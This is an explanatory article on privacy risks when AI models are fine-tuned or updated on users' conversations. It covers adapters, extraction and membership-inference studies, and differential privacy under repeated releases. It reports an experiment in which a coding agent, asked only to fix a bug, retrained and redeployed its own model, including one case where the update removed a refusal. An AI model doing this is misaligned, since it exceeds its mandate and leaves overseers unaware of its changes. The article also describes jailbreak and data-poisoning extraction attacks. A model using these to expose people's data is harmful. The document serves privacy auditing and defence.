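Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only the two small tables B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

IrregularChat, an online community, used this method to turn Google's open model Gemma 4 31B into an assistant for its members. The group trained it on 4,178 examples from sources such as its wiki, question-and-answer pages and discussion summaries. The adapter has 267 million weights, compared with 31.5 billion in the whole model. At two bytes per weight, it would take up about half a gigabyte, so a company could plausibly store one for each business customer.

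People have also trained models on their own messages. Willison's collection *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”* includes an early project whose maker turned the messages in a Mac's iMessage database into training examples and fine-tuned a model on them. Such a database contains messages from friends and relatives as well as the owner's. Even if only the owner uses the model, it has been trained on messages from people who probably never agreed to that.

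Individuals and groups ran these projects for themselves. The large consumer assistants described earlier instead personalise their answers by adding saved text to the context. According to Tangle, which sells tools for building agents, most "self-improving" agents that companies can release without their own training systems similarly change their prompts, tools and memory, and leave the model's weights alone. A customer who hears that an agent learns from use should therefore ask which of these it changes.

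Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring an approach in between, which is to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work, since each group's own interactions can serve as its training data. They do not say whether each organisation would get an adapter or a complete model. Whether a model is tailored to an organisation or a type of work matters for privacy, because a model for one bank would learn from that bank's employees, while a model for banking in general would learn from competing banks and then serve all of them.

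### Weights changed for one task

In test-time training, the system changes the weights after it receives a task and before it finishes the answer. In the simplest version, it treats the input as a training example:

$$\theta_x = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(x;\, \theta)$$

The model then answers with the temporary weights θₓ. To analyse a long contract, for example, the system can take a few training steps on the contract itself. This makes the original assurance literally false, because the model learns from the user's text while answering.

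If the system discards θₓ afterwards, other users face no additional risk, because the next request starts from θ again. If the system keeps θₓ to save time on the next contract, it has created a new file that contains information from the first contract. If it uses that file for other customers, it has made a shared update.

Test-time training of language models is still mostly a research topic. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model can use feedback on a task to decide how to update its own weights. To keep the problem manageable, they allowed only one round of self-improvement and one kind of update, training on ordinary next-token prediction.

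### Agents that retrain the model they run on

So far a person has decided that training should happen. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular on 16 September 2026, describes experiments in which an agent made that decision. Irregular loaded two copies of an open model from the same checkpoint. One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language invented for the test.

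The application initially got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong output and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the system for releasing a new version. It identified the model as the cause, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version with the new one. The new weights then served the application's users and any later copy of the agent.

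Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the update. Irregular also showed that a model updated this way could learn sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the update removed a refusal the model had learned.

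In these controlled experiments, the agent had permissions over the model's weights that a customer's agent would not have over those of ChatGPT or Claude. The risk is greater for a company that runs an open model on its own servers, as many do to keep their data private. An engineer there might tell staff in good faith that nobody trains the model on their documents, unaware that an agent did so last week while fixing a bug. To prevent this, the company can let agents read the weights but require a person to approve any new weights before they are used.

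### From months to hours, and from one model to many files

With shared updates, the original argument is still true for each answer, but the protection it describes doesn't last as long. Suppose a programmer with Privacy Mode off pastes in code containing the name of an unannounced product at 9 a.m. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, and a training cycle takes about five hours. By late afternoon, other customers could be using weights that the session helped to change. If the developer replaced the model only once or twice a year, the programmer would have months to notice the mistake and delete the session.

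The session is a tiny part of a batch of billions of tokens, so its effect on the weights is probably small, though that doesn't establish how much an attacker could recover from them. The effect can last because each checkpoint starts from the one before, but it may end when the company starts again from an older model. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so changes to Composer 2's weights from customers' use presumably did not carry over directly to Composer 2.5. The customers' data could still reach the new model if Cursor had stored it and trained on it again. Frequent updates also make it harder to give a mathematical privacy guarantee, since each one can reveal a little more.

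Keeping separate weights for each user restores most of the original protection. If θ is the shared weights and Δ is the changes in one user's adapter, the model uses θ + Δ to answer that user and θ to answer everyone else, so a stranger's prompt cannot extract anything from Δ. This holds as long as the provider never trains θ on the same conversations and the software never loads the wrong adapter. Like a separate memory, an adapter is still exposed to anyone who can log in to the account or message the user's agent.

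Deletion is also simpler in principle. If the provider has kept θ separate, it can remove everything the model learned from that user by erasing the adapter. But it has to find every copy, including any backups, earlier versions kept in case an update fails, and temporary weights saved from test-time training. An engineer may also have merged the adapter into a complete model to make it run faster, and deleting the adapter file doesn't change the merged model. If the provider keeps the training examples, it can rebuild the adapter after deleting it.

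The provider therefore needs a record of every weight file, the people whose data went into it, and the other files made from it. The record would not include a weight file that an agent created without telling anyone.

An adapter shared within an organisation keeps the organisation's data from competitors but not from colleagues. At a law firm that represents two rival companies, lawyers on one case may not be allowed to see documents from the other, yet both teams would use weights trained on both sets. If one client then asked the firm to delete its data, the firm would have to discard the whole adapter or train a new one without that client's documents, because it could not erase only that client's part.

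## What can be recovered from weights trained on user data

Most of the text a model trains on cannot be recovered from its weights by any known method. But some passages can be recovered word for word, and even the researchers who trained the model cannot reliably predict which. The risk is greatest for details that appear many times in the training data. Later training can increase this risk, and so can another user who plants examples in the same data.

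### From GPT-2 to the chatbots of 2025

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They queried the model and recovered hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Each passage came from just one document, though a document can contain the same string many times. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

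Chatbots can reveal their training data even though companies train them to hold a conversation instead of continuing a text, and to refuse some requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT for about $200, including personal information about dozens of people. They asked it to keep repeating a single word until it stopped behaving like a chatbot and output other text. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), this attack produced up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as ordinary queries.

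In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used best-of-N jailbreaking, which means trying many variations of a request until one works. After 258 variations, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book almost verbatim. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 variations and stopped after the first chapter, having reproduced 4.0%.

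Famous books are a poor guide to how much of a private conversation could be recovered, because copies and quotations of them are all over the web. The researchers also chose mainly books that another model had memorised heavily. Even so, most of their attempts on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less. But the test shows that refusals and filters at four leading companies did not reliably stop models from outputting memorised text. The experiment did not cover the newer models these companies have since released.

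### What makes fine-tuning data recoverable

User conversations usually enter a model after pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text and books. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) measured how often a detail has to appear in this later data before an attacker can recover it. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on 75,000 ordinary examples, among which they planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers ("canaries"), each appearing between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text that came before each canary and asked the model to complete it.

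The attack almost never recovered canaries that appeared only once. On Llama 3.2 1B, it recovered 16.4% of those that appeared 5 times, 64.4% of those that appeared 10 times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 canaries at every frequency, so that differences in how easy the canaries were to recover couldn't explain the result.

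| Times each canary appeared | Share recovered from Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The threshold differed widely between models of similar size. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing at 10 repetitions but 61.7% at 50. A company therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions found safe for one model is safe for another.

The number of training passes matters for a similar reason. The researchers went through the data three times, so the model was trained three times even on a canary that appeared only once in the data. Each additional pass can further raise the probability of the same text.

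Rare text is easier to extract than common text. A model already predicts common phrases well, so they produce a small loss and a small update, and thousands of other examples also change the same weights. An unusual surname or an access key produces a large loss, and little else in the data counteracts its effect. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues planted five-word test phrases, called canaries, in Wikipedia text (*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, 2019). When the canaries were scarce, training raised word probabilities in a canary made entirely of rare words more than five times as much as in any canary that included common words.

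Xiong and colleagues also report that larger models memorise more and faster, and that models tend to forget examples from early in training unless those examples are repeated. Fine-tuning comes late, so the model is less likely to forget its examples. Noor and colleagues used models with only one or two billion weights and trained them with LoRA adapters, so a much larger commercial model might memorise a canary after fewer repetitions. But a company may train on far more data at once, which gives each example less influence.

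The researchers also tried gradient clipping, which caps how far any one example can move the weights. It delayed extraction on two of the models, but on Gemma 3 it raised the share recovered at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%. Only training with differential privacy stopped every attack they tried, and it reduced accuracy considerably.

### A fact that one user repeats

These results suggest that a single mention of a diagnosis is fairly safe from verbatim extraction if the company trains on it once. But much user data is repetitive. Someone who uses an assistant for work may paste the same email signature a hundred times, and a coding tool may read the same password from a configuration file in every session. The name of a user's child may come up in conversations about school, holidays and health.

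Chat applications can add more copies of a message to the training data, because they resend earlier messages with each new one. If the company turns each request into a separate training example, a sentence from the start of a twenty-message conversation may appear in twenty examples.

Companies can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data without duplicates. But a program that looks for repeated passages will miss a phone number that appears in fifty different sentences. A privacy guarantee that covers one record is also weaker when the same information appears in several records. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) develops a guarantee for single prompts and notes that a person who contributed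 several prompts needs a guarantee that covers them all.

Noor and colleagues repeated identical records, so their experiment does not show what happens when the wording changes. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this with ConPriv-Bench, which they introduced in *Decoupling Knowledge and Privacy*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on three tasks in succession: replying in a dialogue, describing structured data and describing tables. They invented 96 users and included each user's email address in 18 different examples per task, or 54 in all.

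The researchers then sent 5,184 queries asking for email addresses, half of them about users who were not in the training data. In their main results, the attacker could sample up to 32 answers per query, and a query succeeded if any answer contained the complete address. When the model trained on one task after another, 21.41% of the queries about users in the training data succeeded.

The success rate rose to 59.84% when the researchers used replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into later training. Developers use replay because a model trained only on new material tends to lose old skills. Here it improved the model's final performance but also reinforced its memorisation of the addresses. A provider that keeps old conversations and replays them to stabilise its updates may also reinforce the model's memorisation of what they contain.

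ConPriv-Bench is a demanding test, because its training examples taught the model to add a user's email address to its replies. It does not show how long a fact survives after the user stops mentioning it, since the addresses appeared in all three tasks. The researchers' defence, which lowers the probability of each address after every task, cut recovery of complete addresses to zero. It needs a label on every sensitive string, which is practical for email addresses but not for a remark that implies an illness.

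### What reinforcement learning memorises from its own data

A provider that learns from ratings may never train its model to imitate what users wrote. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether this protects users' text. They generated 6,554 Python programs and put file paths containing invented people's names into some of them. They trained one model directly on the programs. For another, they used the programs to train a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning. They also tested direct preference learning, which trains the assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model.

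| Use of the programs | Lines of code memorised | Personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | 18.2% | 0.6% |

The last row comes from a different model, Gemma 2B, so its figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, two companies could both truthfully say they "learn from feedback" while one ran about twenty times the risk of the other. The reward model's scores evidently conveyed very little of the code.

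Reinforcement learning also needs prompts, and the model could memorise those. After 70 passes through the data, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them, and the share stayed below 1% with larger models and other data. Text memorised before reinforcement learning was more persistent. Of 319 lines of code that the model had memorised in fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% could still be recovered after reinforcement learning.

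How much the model retains depends partly on a penalty that developers often add to the reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Pr\nolimits_{\theta} \,\|\, \Pr\nolimits_{\theta_0}\big)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the weights before reinforcement learning, and D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. A large α keeps the model close to its starting point, so it retains what it had already memorised. With α at 0.5, the model reproduced 54.8% of the file paths it had learned in fine-tuning, the same share as before reinforcement learning. That share fell to 12.6% with α at 0.005, but the model also memorised slightly more of the new prompts, so a company cannot minimise both kinds of leakage with this setting alone.

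This result is reassuring for users whose ratings go only into a reward model. It applies less to coding agents, which can be rewarded for answers that copy a password from the prompt. Pappu and colleagues tested whether the model could complete its training prompts, so they would not have measured this kind of leak.

Other studies have found clearer traces of post-training data, which is used after pretraining. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) examines one model fine-tuned on examples and another trained by reinforcement learning. The attack prompts a model with little more than the special markers that normally surround a user's message. Many outputs were identical to training examples or very close to them.

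A model trained with reinforcement learning can also reveal which prompts it was trained on, even without repeating them. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers to a prompt become more alike once it has trained on that prompt. They sampled many answers to each prompt and counted the character changes needed to turn one answer into another. Unusually similar answers suggested that the prompt had been in the training data.

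This test's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training prompt above one the model never trained on. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The test averaged 0.70 over eight models, while six older methods averaged between 0.42 and 0.60. An attacker would need to have the exact prompt already and would still often be wrong, so the test is more useful for auditing a company than for spying on a stranger.

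### Harmless training that brings back old memories

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, August 2026) showed that reinforcement learning can expose private data that is not in the material used for that training. The study used email addresses from a standard public data set of staff emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Three open models had already memorised some of these addresses in pretraining but rarely revealed them.

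The researchers trained each model to answer 1,052 factual questions, such as when a little-known person was born, by rewarding correct answers. The questions contained no email addresses. The researchers then asked the models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, excluding any address that someone could work out from the employee's name. They also asked the models to list any email addresses they had memorized.

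| Model | Share of 200 addresses recovered, before and after | Real addresses listed without a name, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 to 0.050 | 0 to 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 to 0.135 | 5 to 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 to 0.370 | 50 to 83 |

On DeepSeek-V3.1, this means recovering 74 people's addresses instead of 31. The researchers also asked about 100 invented employees and never got one of the invented addresses, so the model was not just guessing more freely. It refused as often as before, and the models' scores on a general knowledge test held steady. A company that checked only refusals and general ability before releasing an update would have missed the change.

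The likely explanation is that rewarding a model for recalling obscure facts makes it better at recalling obscure facts of all kinds, including people's addresses. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about commercial products. A coding assistant, for example, is rewarded for code that users keep, which may not improve its recall of names. The researchers also used no penalty for drifting from the original model, and they reported the checkpoint at which recovery peaked. The Enron emails have been public for two decades, so the models may have been trained on many copies of them. A company whose product learns from feedback should still repeat its extraction tests after every update, including on data from long ago.

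An attacker who has a copy of the weights can produce a similar effect deliberately. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on Enron names and addresses, then on unrelated Wikipedia text until the addresses became harder to recover. Their attack prompts the model for people's addresses, keeps the guesses that the model rates most probable, and fine-tunes the model on them. The attacker needs no real addresses, and the guesses can be about people other than the targets.

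The attack recovered between 6 and 21 percentage points more of the target addresses. To check whether the models had only learned the usual format of Enron addresses, the researchers applied the same trained adapters to two matching models. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% on the model that had previously been trained on the targets, but did not rise on the one that had not.

The attack worked poorly when the researchers paired names with random strings, so it is less of a threat to passwords than to email addresses that follow a company's pattern. The attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model and read its probabilities, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't do but anyone can do once a company publishes the model's weights. If a company releases an open model trained on its customers' conversations, a test on the day of release can't show what others could recover by training it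 further.

### A user who plants examples in the training data

When a company trains on its users' conversations, an attacker can become one of those users. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) tested whether such an attacker could make the finished model reveal what other people had contributed. The attacker did not know the other contributions and could see only the finished model's text output.

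The attacker submits an ordinary question and answer, such as a problem about matrices with its solution. They also submit a second exchange, in which the user asks for a question about matrices and the assistant replies with that problem. Several dozen such pairs of exchanges train the model to answer a request for a question with one from its training data. After the model's release, the attacker asks for questions on about 400 topics, many times each, and the model produces other users' questions as well as the attacker's.

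With 50 planted examples, the share of other people's questions that the model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 1.90% to 5.85% on Llama 3.1 8B. The planted records made up no more than about 2% of the data and look like normal use of a study aid. The best filter tested missed most of them or flagged too many harmless ones, with an F1 score of 0.378.

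The data sets contained mathematics and programming problems, which are more uniform than private conversations. In the main experiments, the training loss also covered the users' questions, so the model learned to write them. A developer can avoid training the model directly to do this by setting the loss weights of users' messages to 0, but the researchers treat this setting as a variation of the attack and don't assume it is safe.

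The attack is most plausible against small data sets. IrregularChat trained its assistant on 4,178 examples, and one member could write 2% of that, or 84 examples, in an afternoon. Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time, so an attacker who needed the same 2% would have to supply at least 20 million tokens for every billion. Furukawa and Oprea did not test data sets of that size, so it is unknown how the number of examples an attacker needs grows with the size of the data set.

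### Comparing a model before and after an update

A company that updates its model gives outsiders two versions to compare. Most of what the versions know is the same, so the differences point to the data that the company added. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement called the differential score:

$$\mathrm{DS}(t_1 \ldots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}}(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1}) \Big]$$

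Each t is a token in a phrase. The formula adds up how much more probable each token has become, given the tokens before it. An attacker searches for the phrases with the highest scores.

Suppose a user's conversation contains the canary "The gate code is 4937", and the company trains a model on it. An attacker gives the words "The gate code is" to versions of the model trained with and without that conversation, and records the probability each version assigns to each digit. The numbers here are made up.

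| Next digit | Old version | New version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The differential score of the four digits is 1.82. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the probability of the whole code, which has risen from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 19.

Now suppose that many people's codes begin with 1, so the old version gives that digit a probability of 0.30 and the new version 0.26. An attacker with only the new version would guess 1, the most likely first digit, and be wrong. An attacker with both versions can see that the probability of 1 has fallen and that of 4 has more than doubled. Subtracting the old probabilities from the new ones removes what the model would have predicted anyway and leaves the effect of the new data.

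Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues took a model trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments and retrained it with 940 added messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. When they compared the two versions on continuations of the word "Turkey", "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second. The phrase occurred six times in the new messages and never in the Reddit comments. It did not rank in the top 10,000 when they searched the new version alone.

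Comparison can also expose the topic of the new data even when no sentence can be recovered. Some of the highest-scoring phrases in the experiment, such as "Partition of northern Israel", appeared nowhere in the newsgroup but made its topic obvious. A leak of the topic alone may harm a company with an unannounced product.

The risk depends on how the developer updates the model. For one canary that made up a hundred-thousandth of the training tokens, the score was about 3.0 out of a possible 5 when the researchers retrained the model from scratch, however much public text they added to hide it. The score was between 3.3 and 3.6 when they continued training from the old version, as Cursor does with Composer, but fell to 0.26 after another round of training on public text. An attacker would therefore learn most by comparing the versions immediately before and after the conversation entered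 the training data. Frequent releases help the attacker by narrowing each comparison to a few hours of users' activity, though the next release may soon make the signal harder to detect.

Attackers also get less information from commercial products. A chatbot normally shows its words but not their probabilities, so an attacker has to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. A few hundred answers from each version would be enough to distinguish a probability of 8% from one of 20%. If the company withdraws the old version when it releases the new one, the attacker must have asked the right question before then. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that limiting what the model outputs made their attack less effective without making the model less useful. A company that publishes its weights, or keeps old versions available to programmers, gives up part of that protection.

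### How much a failed attack proves

Membership inference often works poorly on pretraining data. A large model may see a web page only once or twice among trillions of tokens, and similar pages make it hard to tell whether the model has seen that exact page. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such tests fall short on individual examples.

Fine-tuning on user data carries a greater risk than pretraining on it, because fine-tuning sets are smaller and developers often go through them several times. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model was trained on a record by putting similar examples into its context and measuring how much they help it predict the record. They help less if the model has already trained on it. The test reached an AUC of 0.942 on conversations between patients and doctors. On a set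 of news articles, it identified 51.8% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. However, the attacker needs the probability of each token, which many chatbots do not show.

Membership inference and extraction can also give different results for the same record. Noor and colleagues used a strong membership test that separated training examples from others with an AUC above 0.96 on several models. When they used its scores to predict which canaries an attacker could extract, the AUC fell to 0.544, barely better than guessing. A company therefore has to run both tests, because an attacker may be able to extract records with unremarkable membership scores and fail to extract records with high ones.

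A failed extraction is weak evidence of safety. In the usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), testers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and count a success only if its next 50 tokens match the document exactly. A reply that changes one word of a medical history counts as a failed extraction but still reveals the history. Testers also often take only the model's most probable answer. If a secret appears in 1% of answers, one attempt will almost certainly miss it, but 300 attempts have a 95% chance of finding it.

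None of the studies described here tested a commercial product that keeps retraining on its users' conversations, and possibly no public study has. The experiments on repeated training used small models and invented or public data, while those on commercial models tested whether books and web pages could be recovered.

An auditor could fill part of this gap without access to the weights. They would type random canaries into several accounts that allow training, some once and others 10 or 50 times, and keep a matching set that they never type. After each update, they would try to extract both sets from a different account. If the typed canaries came out more often than the unused ones, that would show a leak. If 100 canaries went into training and none came out, the auditor could be 95% confident that the attack recovers fewer than about 3% of canaries like these from that version of the model.

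## Differential privacy when a model is updated again and again

A failed attack shows only that one method did not recover one kind of data from one version of a model. Differential privacy limits what any attack on a trained model can reveal about any one record, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The developer adds measured randomness during training, so that leaving out that record would have made little difference to the likely result. A number measures the strength of this guarantee, which weakens each time a provider retrains on the same people's conversations.

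### What epsilon and delta promise

Differential privacy compares two training runs that are the same except that one includes a certain record and the other leaves it out. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA*, state the standard definition. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

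$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. S might be the set of models that complete "The gate code is" with 4937. If including one user's conversation made training far more likely to produce a model in S, the method would violate the definition.

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can learn. When δ is 0, seeing the model can multiply or divide the odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that a colleague's conversation about epilepsy was in the data. If ε is 0.24, studying the model can raise that 1% to at most 1.3%. If ε is 2, the limit is about 7%, and if ε is 10, it is over 99%.

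*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes an ε of 1 as strong and an ε of 10 as reasonable for machine learning. An ε of 10 does not look reasonable in this example, but the calculation assumes the worst possible record and an ideal attacker. The paper cites research suggesting that privately trained models may leak less than the worst case allows. At an ε of 10, much of the reassurance therefore comes from tests of known attacks rather than from the guarantee.

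The δ term allows for rare failures. A method that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. With a δ of one in a million and 100 million records, it would expose about 100 of them. Developers therefore choose a δ far below one divided by the number of records. Google's models described below use a δ of about one in ten billion.

Differential privacy still allows a model to learn general facts. If the model learns from thousands of conversations that people with epilepsy often have to stop driving, it can apply that fact to someone who contributed no data.

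### Clip, add noise and keep count

The usual way to train with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It replaces the average gradient in an ordinary training step with

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{m} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 C^2 I) \right)$$

Here g is the gradient for one of the m records in the batch, and ‖g‖ is its length. The fraction clips the gradient, shortening it to length C if it is longer and leaving it alone otherwise, so a record with an unusual surname can't move the weights further than any other record can. The last term is the noise, a random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.

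Neither clipping nor noise is enough alone. In tests by Noor and colleagues, clipping without noise did not reliably prevent extraction. Noise without clipping gives no guarantee, because for any fixed amount of noise, an unusual enough record could have a gradient large enough to stand out.

The developer also has to track how much training reveals about the records it uses. Each step reveals a little, and a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total. If the software picks each batch at random and keeps the choice secret, each step reveals less, because an attacker can't tell whether a given record was in the batch.

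The noise does not grow with the batch, so larger batches make it smaller relative to the signal. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with about a billion weights, trained with a σ of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 records, each a piece of text. At that σ, the noise across all the weights has a combined length of roughly 19,000 times C. The clipped gradients of 518,000 records can add up to as much as 518,000 times C if they all point the same way, so the signal can be larger than the noise. With 1,000 records, the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the signal.

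### One chat or everything a user wrote

The definition protects "one record", and the developer decides what counts as one. This choice, the unit of privacy, can matter more than ε.

Suppose a user contributes 500 chats and the guarantee covers one chat at a time. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, give the rule for k records together:

$$\Big( k\varepsilon,\;\; \delta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e^{j\varepsilon} \Big)$$

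If a user has 500 chats and ε is 2 for each one, ε for the user is 1,000, which is effectively no protection. Even an ε of 0.01 per chat becomes 5 for the user, which could multiply an attacker's odds by 148, and δ grows by a factor of about 14,700. To give this user an ε of 2, the developer would need an ε of 0.004 per chat.

It is better to make the user the unit. The training software combines all 500 chats into one change to the weights and clips it to length C, so together they can move the weights no further than a single chat from somebody else could. But if each user writes 500 chats, a million chats give the developer only 2,000 units over which to average out the noise, instead of a million.

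User-level privacy still covers only what one user contributed. If a man tells an assistant about his wife's epilepsy, her diagnosis counts as part of his data, not hers. If ten relatives mention it, an attacker may be able to learn it even though the guarantee holds for each relative. Someone with two accounts counts as two users unless the provider links them.

### What a year of updates costs

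To add up the cost of many updates, developers often use a variant of the definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke set out in 2016. It measures the cost of each release by a number ρ. The costs of successive releases add up, and a simple formula converts the total into ε:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Suppose each update adds a privacy loss of ρ = 0.001 for every user whose data it includes, and δ is one in a million. The table shows the result after a year for users who take part at different rates. The last row matches the five-hour cycle that Cursor described for its coding model.

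| Updates that include the user | Total ρ | ε | Largest factor by which an attacker's odds can rise | What a 1% suspicion can become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 12 (monthly) | 0.012 | 0.83 | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| 365 (daily) | 0.365 | 4.9 | about 130 | 56% |
| 1,752 (every five hours) | 1.752 | 11.6 | about 108,000 | 99.9% |

The last two columns leave out δ, which adds a very small chance of something worse.

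A provider could truthfully advertise an ε of 0.24 for each update while the total for its most frequent users reaches 11.6 over the year. Ten years of daily updates would raise that total to 17.9, so a budget that the provider resets every January does not describe what a long-standing customer has revealed.

If each user's data enters only one update, ε stays at 0.24 for that user however many updates follow. Later versions start from weights that the user's data helped to set, but ε already accounts for that influence. Further processing of a differentially private result doesn't increase ε, as long as it doesn't use the original data again.

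A provider that wants to use everyone's data every five hours and still keep ε at 0.24 for the year would need about 42 times as much noise in each update. It could offset the effect on quality by including 42 times as many people in each update, but few companies have enough users. Limiting how often each person takes part is much easier. Someone whose conversations enter training once a month gets an ε of 0.83 with no extra noise.

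### Publishing every version

If a company releases a new checkpoint every few hours, an attacker can study all of them, so the privacy guarantee has to cover the whole series. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement, known as continual release. Under it, if two streams of data differ at one point in time, the probability of any sequence of outputs can differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

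With simple training steps at a constant learning rate, the model's weights equal the starting weights minus a multiple of the sum of all the gradients so far. Publishing each checkpoint is therefore like publishing a running total of the gradients. A gradient from the first update is part of all 1,752 totals in the year. If the company adds separate noise to each total, it must count the privacy loss from that gradient 1,752 times.

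Tree aggregation avoids this by adding noise to partial sums. The software adds up the gradients from updates 1 and 2, from 3 and 4, and so on, then from each block of four updates, each block of eight, and so on, doubling the block size each time. It adds noise once to each block and combines the noisy blocks to get every running total. The total after 13 updates, for example, combines the blocks for updates 1 to 8, updates 9 to 12, and update 13 alone. The total after 1,752 updates needs only six blocks, of 1,024, 512, 128, 64, 16 and 8 updates.

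A gradient belongs to only one block of each size, so it contributes to about 12 partial sums rather than 1,752. The company could instead add noise once to each update. Each gradient would then affect only one noisy value, but the final total would contain 1,752 separate noise terms. For the same privacy, the noise in the final total is about a fifth as large with the tree.

The tree reduces the privacy loss from one contribution affecting many checkpoints. It helps much less when a user contributes new data to every update, because that user's data is then in every block.

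Privacy under continual release can require more data, whatever algorithm is used. Mehrotra and colleagues studied a simplified model in which a program sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For some collections of k possible languages, they found that one example is enough without privacy, but a private program needs a number of examples at least proportional to k/ε, so halving ε doubles that minimum.

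### How the tree reached Google's keyboard

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) turned tree aggregation into a training method called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader). Google needed it for the models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Google trains these models by federated learning, in which each phone computes a change to the weights from its own text and sends the change, but not the text, to a server.

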